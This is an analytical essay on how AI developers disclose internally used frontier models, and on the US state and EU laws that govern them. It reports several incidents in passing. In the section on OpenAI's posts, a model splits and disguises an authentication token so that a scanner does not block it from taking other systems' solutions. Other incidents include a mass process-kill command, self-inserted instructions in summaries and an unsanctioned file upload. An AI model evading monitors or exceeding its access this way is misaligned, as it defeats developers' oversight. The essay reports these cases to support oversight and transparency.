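Some answers could reveal where a company uses models in its training, or an application that no rival has thought of. A public summary can therefore stay general ("coding", "generating training data"), while trusted evaluators learn about the specific pipelines. OpenAI has already said publicly that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex versions. Embarrassment is harder to avoid, because a company that admits to little human review will attract criticism. Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully remove this drawback.

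The questions about safety mitigations cover how the developer monitors and controls the model and how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards. They also cover the model's scores on tests of misalignment and on tests of how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Outsiders can find vulnerabilities that the developer has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new ones.

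Test scores should come with observations from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models prone to reasoning about their tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave inaccurate estimates of how often they would misbehave.

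Publishing the details of a safeguard could help a thief or a misaligned model bypass it. Charnock and colleagues address this by treating alignment training separately from safeguards. A developer can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a specific weakness. The developer should publish only an outline of its monitors and filters, and send the details to trusted reviewers through the secure channels auditors already use.

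Governance covers the uses the developer forbids, its rules for staff, who can use the model, how often the developer reviews its practices, and what it plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour. The developer might forbid releasing code into a live product without supervision, or letting a model change its own weights. A list of forbidden uses shows whether the developer has thought about particular dangers, and the number and seniority of people with access help outsiders judge the risk from insiders.

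Companies may resist these questions because the answers could expose weak internal rules. A company might even examine its own practices less closely to avoid having to publish what it finds, or argue that its rules are good enough because a rival's are weaker. Charnock and colleagues suggest combining public summaries with confidential reviews, which should make companies less defensive. But a confidential review puts less pressure on a company that decides to ignore it.

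For companies unwilling to answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues pick out four that offer large benefits at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

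This is a good selection, but even the full list of 15 questions doesn't cover which usual tests the developer skipped. A developer could answer them all truthfully without revealing that it had never tested an internal model's knowledge of biological weapons. The list also doesn't cover when internal use began. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each deployment had been running but gave the question lower priority. They would like developers to disclose recent incidents, though their table covers only the channels for reporting them.

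A useful statement of missing tests would start from the assessment of the developer's last released model. For each test, the developer would state whether it ran the test on the version staff are using, an older checkpoint, or neither. It would give a reason for each gap, name the evidence it relied on instead, and mark any saturated tests. The statement might take a page or two and would reveal nothing about how the company trains its models.

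### The public, regulators and outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish a general report, with redactions where necessary, and give more detailed private reports to regulators or independent evaluators. For now, they largely let companies decide which details go in which report.

What a company discloses to each recipient can reasonably depend on what that recipient can do with the information. The public can't inspect a monitoring system, but it can press a company that monitors little of its internal traffic, so it needs to know what share the company monitors. A regulator can compare companies and hold each one to its written record, so it needs exact figures in a consistent form, along with serious failures and the company's response. An evaluator needs access to the monitoring system itself and permission to attack it, because Rein could not have found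 what he did from descriptions alone.

Only the evaluator is well placed to check whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their proposal, since a developer could understate the risk from a model that no outsider can examine. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can later be used against them. Such a record deters false statements somewhat, but is less effective at deterring omissions.

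OpenAI began giving evaluators this kind of access in November. The first participants are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

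*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms, which show how much an evaluator with good access may still have to leave out. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

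These terms protect readers somewhat, because Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But readers may still have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence, as they did with METR's November study of Anthropic. thezvi also points out that the access is less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators the same access as employees.

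The public will probably also have to wait for the results. If Apollo started work on the day of the announcement, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Giving evaluators early access can make internal use safer during that wait, but only if OpenAI acts on what they find before they publish.

### The calendar, the start of use and jumps in capability

Anthropic reports on its internal models mainly on a schedule. Its August 2026 Risk Report covered the period to 15 July and was published 30 days later, on 14 August, according to The Next Web. SiliconANGLE says the reports come out every three to six months.

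After staff start using a model, the public waits for the next coverage date and then for Anthropic to publish. Suppose publishing always takes 30 days. If staff start using the model on a coverage date, the public hears about it 30 days later. If they start the day after, the wait is about four months on a three-month cycle and about seven on a six-month cycle. The average wait over every possible starting date is roughly two and a half months on the three-month cycle and four months on the six-month cycle.

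Anthropic disclosed Model 2 fairly quickly by this standard. It finished training the model in July, at most about six weeks before the report, although staff may have used earlier checkpoints before training ended. If training had finished two weeks later, readers might not have learned about the model until some time between November and February, unless Anthropic had judged the added risk significant enough to require a separate analysis.

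With a fixed disclosure schedule, anyone can see when a company misses a deadline, but the wait can be just as long for a much stronger model as for a minor one.

A rule based on capability avoids that problem if the developer notices the jump in capability. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement came about two weeks before the first customers got access, so outsiders had some warning. But a developer that skips the relevant tests may have nothing to announce, which is also a weakness of Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal.

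The start of internal use could trigger a disclosure without depending on a test result. Anthropic and OpenAI both review models before opening them to staff, which gives these two companies a natural moment to report. Charnock and colleagues doubt that the start of internal use offers such a moment, because developers keep training and updating their internal systems. The main difficulty with reporting at this point is the number of checkpoints.

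Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer report whenever its internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. To define a significant change, they point to a proposal by the think tank IAPS that a developer should update its report when something invalidates the safety case it last published. The length of the update would depend on how much capability or risk had increased, so a quarter with no important change might need only a brief confirmation. Charnock and colleagues would also require an update when a developer gives models a new kind of privileged work, even if the developer thinks the old safety case covers that work.

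They admit that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports. A company could reduce this problem by separating the announcement from the analysis. It would publish a short notice whenever it gave most of its technical staff access to a model stronger than any it had already disclosed. The notice would include the date, the main uses, a rough comparison with the company's best public model and a list of skipped tests. The full analysis would follow in the next scheduled report. Staff who had just reviewed the model before its internal use would already know everything in the notice.

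### The Model 2 disclosure

The table compares the Model 2 disclosure with the main items in the framework, plus the statement of omitted tests. The grades are based on Anthropic's statements to the press and on published accounts of its 186-page report. Those accounts may leave out some details.

| Item | Grade | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in ability from released models | Given | A comparison with Mythos 5, an index score and a CoBench score |
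| Scores on public benchmarks | Partly given | One index score that combines many benchmarks |
| Kinds of work | Given | Coding, agents, data generation and other engineering |
| Amount of use | Partly given | "Heavily", with no figure |
| Human review of changes to training | Missing | No proportion |
| Monitoring | Given | The share of internal traffic covered, by type, and some weaknesses |
| Results of alignment tests | Partly given | A judgement in words, without a full assessment behind it |
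| Staff access | Partly given | Limited at first, then wider, with no number of staff |
| Incidents | Partly given | A break-in by an unreleased model, but not whether it was Model 2 |
| Omitted tests | Partly given | That the full assessment was incomplete, with no list of tests |

On this reading, Anthropic mostly answered three of the four priority questions. It described the behaviours it watched for, how the model's abilities compared with those of Mythos 5, and its monitoring.

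Readers learned how much of Model 2's traffic other models monitored, but not how much of its work a person checked before it went into training. This omission matters more for Model 2 than for many models, because the code and training data it produces could carry faults into later models.

The statement about omitted tests was useful but too general. Readers had to look up what Anthropic had tested on a released model, such as Claude Opus 5, to guess which results were missing. They also could not tell whether Anthropic planned to run the remaining tests later, or would have stopped using the model if a late result had been bad.

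### OpenAI's posts on internal models

OpenAI publishes much of its information about internal models in separate posts, each about a single model, incident or measurement. Its post of 20 July 2026 is about the long-horizon model whose internal use it had paused. Two months before the post, that model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The post is especially informative about the model's failures.

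In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the software that graded them. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. It openly described the purpose of these steps in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. This example is more informative than a score because it shows why a monitor that judges each action separately can miss the combined effect of several actions.

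OpenAI also described some of the less serious misconduct that its new safeguards missed. The model once ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before taking effect. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer.

The post is much weaker on quantities. OpenAI did not disclose how many employees had used the model, how often it misbehaved, how long the pause lasted or what share of misconduct the new safeguards caught. Outsiders had known since May that the model existed and was good at mathematics, but they learned about its failures only when OpenAI published the post, several weeks after restoring staff access.

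A normalised figure can leave out too much. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports one of OpenAI's few figures on usage, a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code. The starting share can't have been above 1%, because the new share can't exceed 100%, but the new share could be 2% or 80%. Readers would have learned much more from a rough range for the current share, and OpenAI could have given one without revealing how it organises its research.

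In September, OpenAI set deadlines for disclosing incidents. Any employee can report suspected misconduct by a model, and the company then sorts the case by how much investigation it needs. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that the process covers everything from development to deployment and that incidents can qualify even if they caused no harm.

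OpenAI published the first six reports on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that show how much faster the new deadlines are. OpenAI found one unreleased model inserting unrelated instructions into its own summaries on 9 August, 38 days before publication. It found that another had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it on 25 May, 114 days before publication. The company previously waited to collect several cases before publishing, but now intends to publish even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour.

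This is better than a periodic report for anyone who needs to respond to a specific fault. It can't replace one, because OpenAI cautioned that the six cases did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred. Deadlines also don't shorten the time before an employee notices something and reports it.

The safety requirements of 18 November are more general. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's protections during research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. This coverage appears broader than what Anthropic described in August. However, generating training data may not require tools, so OpenAI's guarantee could leave out the kind of work that Anthropic monitored least.

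ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut off its frontier training environments from the live internet and requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which it expects to slow releases. Once a model enters internal use, however, staff can let it reach much of the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. The article also says OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order.

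Measures like these address many of the questions about safety mitigations and governance. But they apply to OpenAI's models in general, so a reader who wants to judge the risk from a particular model still needs to know that it exists, what staff use it for, and what evidence of its alignment is missing.

### OpenAI's figures on pretraining

On 22 November, OpenAI published a measurement that can cover models before their release. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen in training. The text comes from OpenAI's own code. A model reads it one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For N tokens, the score is:

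log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens

A lower score means better predictions. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, each corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
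|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model OpenAI used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Major new mathematical results |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Although the differences look small, Pachocki argues that improvements on this measure have repeatedly brought abilities nobody predicted. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

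OpenAI's perplexity figures are a valuable disclosure because they cover its newest work. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes a large improvement on OpenAI's chart from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI has a model stronger than GPT-6.2 in at least this respect. For GPT-6.2, they can also consult system cards, which cover whether the model gets round restrictions, misleads users or takes destructive actions. The chart doesn't provide that information about the next model.

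The measure can also miss a great deal of progress. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly because the company trained them to reason at length, which doesn't lower perplexity.

Comparing companies would be harder still, because they train on different data and split text into tokens differently, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. Differences in token length may even distort OpenAI's own chart, because the company changed how it splits text after GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data. As PYMNTS reports, Microsoft's AI chief also thinks that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at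 Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part of it to automation. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Both claims can be true, since they concern different companies and METR measured finished models, but they suggest that companies may be speeding up for different reasons.

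OpenAI published the figures even though they help competitors, a concern Anthropic has cited as a reason for redaction. Pachocki writes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. The example is limited because OpenAI revealed scores and not the methods behind them, but it suggests that a leading developer can publish a measurement of an unreleased model without giving up its most valuable secrets.

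Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on norms for evaluating the next generation of models, and test the safety cases for those models, by the time the models are "first used". The main evidence would then exist before internal use began, and a company could publish at least a summary of it at that point.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no comparable log-perplexity figures are available from other developers and that companies usually treat such data as trade secrets. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in OpenAI's post or early coverage that any other developer had agreed to the proposal. Readers therefore can't use log-perplexity to compare OpenAI's internal models with those of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

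Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot in February and March 2026, but a reader in November could learn little from the pilot about models either company had trained since. xAI was not part of the pilot.

Google DeepMind's safety framework also provides for reviews of some large internal deployments. These reviews could prevent harm even if the results stay private, but they give the public evidence about a particular model only if the company publishes the results. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example of the benchmark reporting that developers already do at release. Doing the same for a model in wide internal use would take little new work, since the company already knows how to run the tests and present the scores.

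## What the law requires for models used only internally

A developer in California must publish a report on a frontier model when it releases the model, but not when its own staff start using it. It must also tell the state, in confidence, what it has concluded about catastrophic risk from internal use. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply to a model that its developer never sells.

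### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a specialised internal version of a large model counts too. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

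Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Internal use is therefore not deployment, however many employees have access. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count either, so letting METR test an unreleased model is not deployment. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview is deployment, because the partners used the model for their own work.

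A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but has no such duty while the model stays inside the company. The report covers the model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

Other duties do apply to internal models. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

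Catastrophic risk here means only the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Ordinary bad code or a small break-in falls well short of this.

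SB 53 largely lets developers decide what goes in their frameworks. It does not specify any tests or define "extensive use". But a developer that breaks a promise in its framework also breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. If it has not assessed a particular model, it has nothing about that model to summarise. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose. A developer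 could apparently discuss its internal models together without saying that one of them is new.

Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will report each year to the Legislature and the governor on safety incidents, but not on the summaries. Outsiders therefore cannot use public records to find out whether Anthropic told California about Model 2 before it told everyone else.

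Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of qualifying incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI described it, involved none of these. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the behavior of OpenAI's agents qualifies. The agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool during a test, but the test was of hacking, not deception.

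Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, even in voluntary reports, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may publish nothing about an internal model, but it can be liable if it publishes a misleading risk rating.

Employees may also alert the authorities. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the public, whether or not the model is on sale. This protection doesn't cover an engineer who only uses the model, but California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report legal violations.

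### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law is in force in December 2026.

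Both states define deployment almost exactly as California does and require similar summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that New York's requirement matches California's. Both states keep the summaries out of public records, require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

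New York's regulator will have more power over the summaries than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), developers send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's similar provision covers incident reports but does not mention the summaries. New York's office can also make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to ask for more detail about internal models without a new statute.

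New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company could train and run an internal model entirely elsewhere, so this limit could matter for internal models, though it hardly matters for products sold nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard because developers will offer their models in all of them, but that reasoning does not apply to models kept internal. If an employee in Manhattan uses a model on a server in Texas, the model may be "operating" partly in New York, but the text of the law does not make this clear.

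New York and Illinois will both require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop a frontier model in the state. The laws require the statement to list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models, so officials would not necessarily learn of unreleased models from it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) phases in its requirements. The disclosure statement is required from 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. The section on internal-use summaries sets no later date, so that duty appears to start when the law does, in 2027. Developers will send the summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

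Illinois requires an audit, but California and New York do not. The auditor must check whether the developer has followed its framework and sent its summaries, and can see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish an overview of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could discover that a company had opened a model to its staff without the review it had promised in its framework. However, the auditor does not have to test the model.

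### Calvin's criticism of Anthropic's compliance framework

These laws hold a developer to its own framework, so its obligations depend largely on how it words that framework. In a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. He says this framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

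If Calvin is right that the compliance framework is the document that counts under California's SB 53, the law does little to enforce Anthropic's promises about internal models. For example, if Anthropic missed its scaling policy's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model, it would break the policy but not necessarily the law.

A framework that did not mention internal use would probably violate SB 53, which requires frameworks to cover that subject. Calvin's charge is narrower. A company could cover the subject by describing how it usually reviews internal models, without promising to review any of them. Testing the charge would require checking Anthropic's framework for a commitment the company could break, such as a named assessment or a condition for giving staff access. Calvin's list does not quote the framework, so it does not establish the claim by itself.

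Dario Amodei replied to Calvin at length. According to thezvi, he defended both the compliance framework and the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

Wanting flexibility is reasonable, because the laws have a weakness. A company that makes a precise promise in its framework risks a penalty that a vaguer competitor avoids. That explains why Anthropic might want few binding provisions, but it does not rebut the charge that Anthropic has none on internal use. New York's version requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which may reduce the advantage of being vague if the regulator insists on it.

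### Whether the EU AI Act covers purely internal use

The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems that contain them, such as chatbots and coding agents. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have extra duties.

The EU AI Act applies to a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines this as supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. For AI systems, the Act also applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo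 Research, says it remains an open question whether purely internal use of a model triggers the Act.

The strongest argument that the law covers internal models starts from the fact that staff usually use them through a chat window or a coding agent. A model combined with such tools is an AI system, and a company that gives this system to its staff in Europe puts it into service for its own use. According to the Commission, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

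The EU AI Act makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On this reading, the exception would not help a company whose internal model is among the strongest in the world. The exception also suggests that the drafters thought the Act would otherwise cover internal use.

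The strongest argument against covering internal models comes from the Act's main text. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* acknowledges that this difference could support the argument that internal use of a model does not trigger the rules. A company that never offers its model to anyone does not supply it to a market in any ordinary sense. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties that its articles leave out.

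Opponents of coverage can also point to the research exclusions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service, and Article 2(6) exempts models and systems made solely for scientific research and development. A company that uses its model only to study and build other models can argue that all of this use is research.

Pistillo proposes reading the exclusions narrowly. Article 2(8) would then cover only work done before internal deployment, and Article 2(6) would cover only a model developed and used for scientific research alone. Under this interpretation, a company could not claim the research exemption for a model like Model 2 if staff also used it for ordinary product engineering.

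Pistillo's reading of the research exclusions is persuasive for a model with many uses, because the exemption requires research to be the sole purpose. The argument about placing on the market is harder to overcome, because it is based on the words of an article and the best reply depends partly on a recital. If every employee who uses the model works in San Francisco, the company has not supplied it for its own use in the Union, and supporters of coverage would have to rely on another part of Article 2, which applies when people in the EU use a system's output. Code that the model wrote for a product on sale in Europe might qualify.

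The Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A court could still disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

### The EU Code of Practice

AI companies can choose to sign the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which sets out a way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter goes further on internal use than the American laws. Pistillo quotes measures that require signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signatories must also describe in a Model Report how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

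These measures clearly matter for a model that a company plans to sell, because the company's duties begin before the sale. LexisNexis notes that the Commission also recognises that some of the Act's duties, including a duty to notify, relate to the development stage. For a model that the company will never sell, the measures apply only if internal use falls within the Act. Whether a company has to assess a model can therefore depend on whether it plans to sell it, even if staff use the model in the same way in both cases.

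An internal model might still appear in the report on a released one. Signatories must outline how they intend to develop the released model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If a company is using a stronger internal model for that work, the outline should reflect it. But the outline need only be a "high-level description". Charnock and colleagues find that the Code, like SB 53, does not specify what to disclose about internal deployments.

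### Four months of internal use under each law

Suppose a large developer trains a model stronger than any on the market. All its research staff use it for four months, and the company never sells it. The model exceeds the computing limit, and some of the staff work in New York, Illinois and the EU. In the table, this use begins on 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. If it took place in the last four months of 2026 instead, only the Californian and European rules could apply.

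| Rules | Whom the developer must tell | What it must tell them | Whether it must test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Only if its own framework promises a test |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | A similar summary, if the model operates partly in the state | Only if its own framework promises a test |
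| Illinois | The state emergency management agency | A similar summary | No; from 2028, only if its own framework promises a test |
| EU, if internal use falls outside the Act | Nobody | Nothing about this model | No |
| EU, if internal use falls within the Act and the developer has signed the Code | The EU's AI Office | A Model Report, including how it uses the model | Yes, including for the ability to automate AI research |

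The developer does not have to tell the public that the model exists in any of these cases. The state agencies would normally receive at least one summary during the four months, because summaries are due every three months. But under California's law, a developer that had set itself a six-month schedule could send none in that time, if the schedule counted as reasonable.

What the state learns depends on what the developer has promised to assess. If the developer's framework requires a full assessment before extensive internal use, the developer must carry one out and summarise the conclusions about internal risk. If the framework allows it to rely on results from a similar, older model, the summary may contain almost no new evidence, which would leave the state little basis for judging the new model.

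If the developer in the example gave even one outside company access to the model for that company's own work, this would count as deployment in California, and the developer would have to publish a transparency report with its risk assessments. Internal use alone does not trigger this requirement, even if thousands of employees have been using the model for months.

Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further on publication than the state laws do. It can require the company to publish an analysis of a model it never releases, if the company judges the added risk significant.

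### Voluntary promises to governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. An auditor under the accord might examine internal models but would lack the legal backing that Illinois will give auditors from 2028.

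A federal executive order also sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models. Crowell & Moring note that the order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power makes a model a frontier model. Companies sometimes inform the government without any formal arrangement, as OpenAI did when it told the White House it was delaying Astra.

Such promises can bring officials useful information sooner than a quarterly summary would. But a company can end them when they become inconvenient, and officials can't penalise it for leaving something out unless another law applies. A company can make a promise more dependable by writing it into the framework that SB 53 requires. If the framework included a commitment to let outside auditors examine internal models, the attorney general could enforce that commitment until the company removed it. The company would then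 have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Congress could replace the state duties with weaker or stronger ones, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. thezvi thought the draft was stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.
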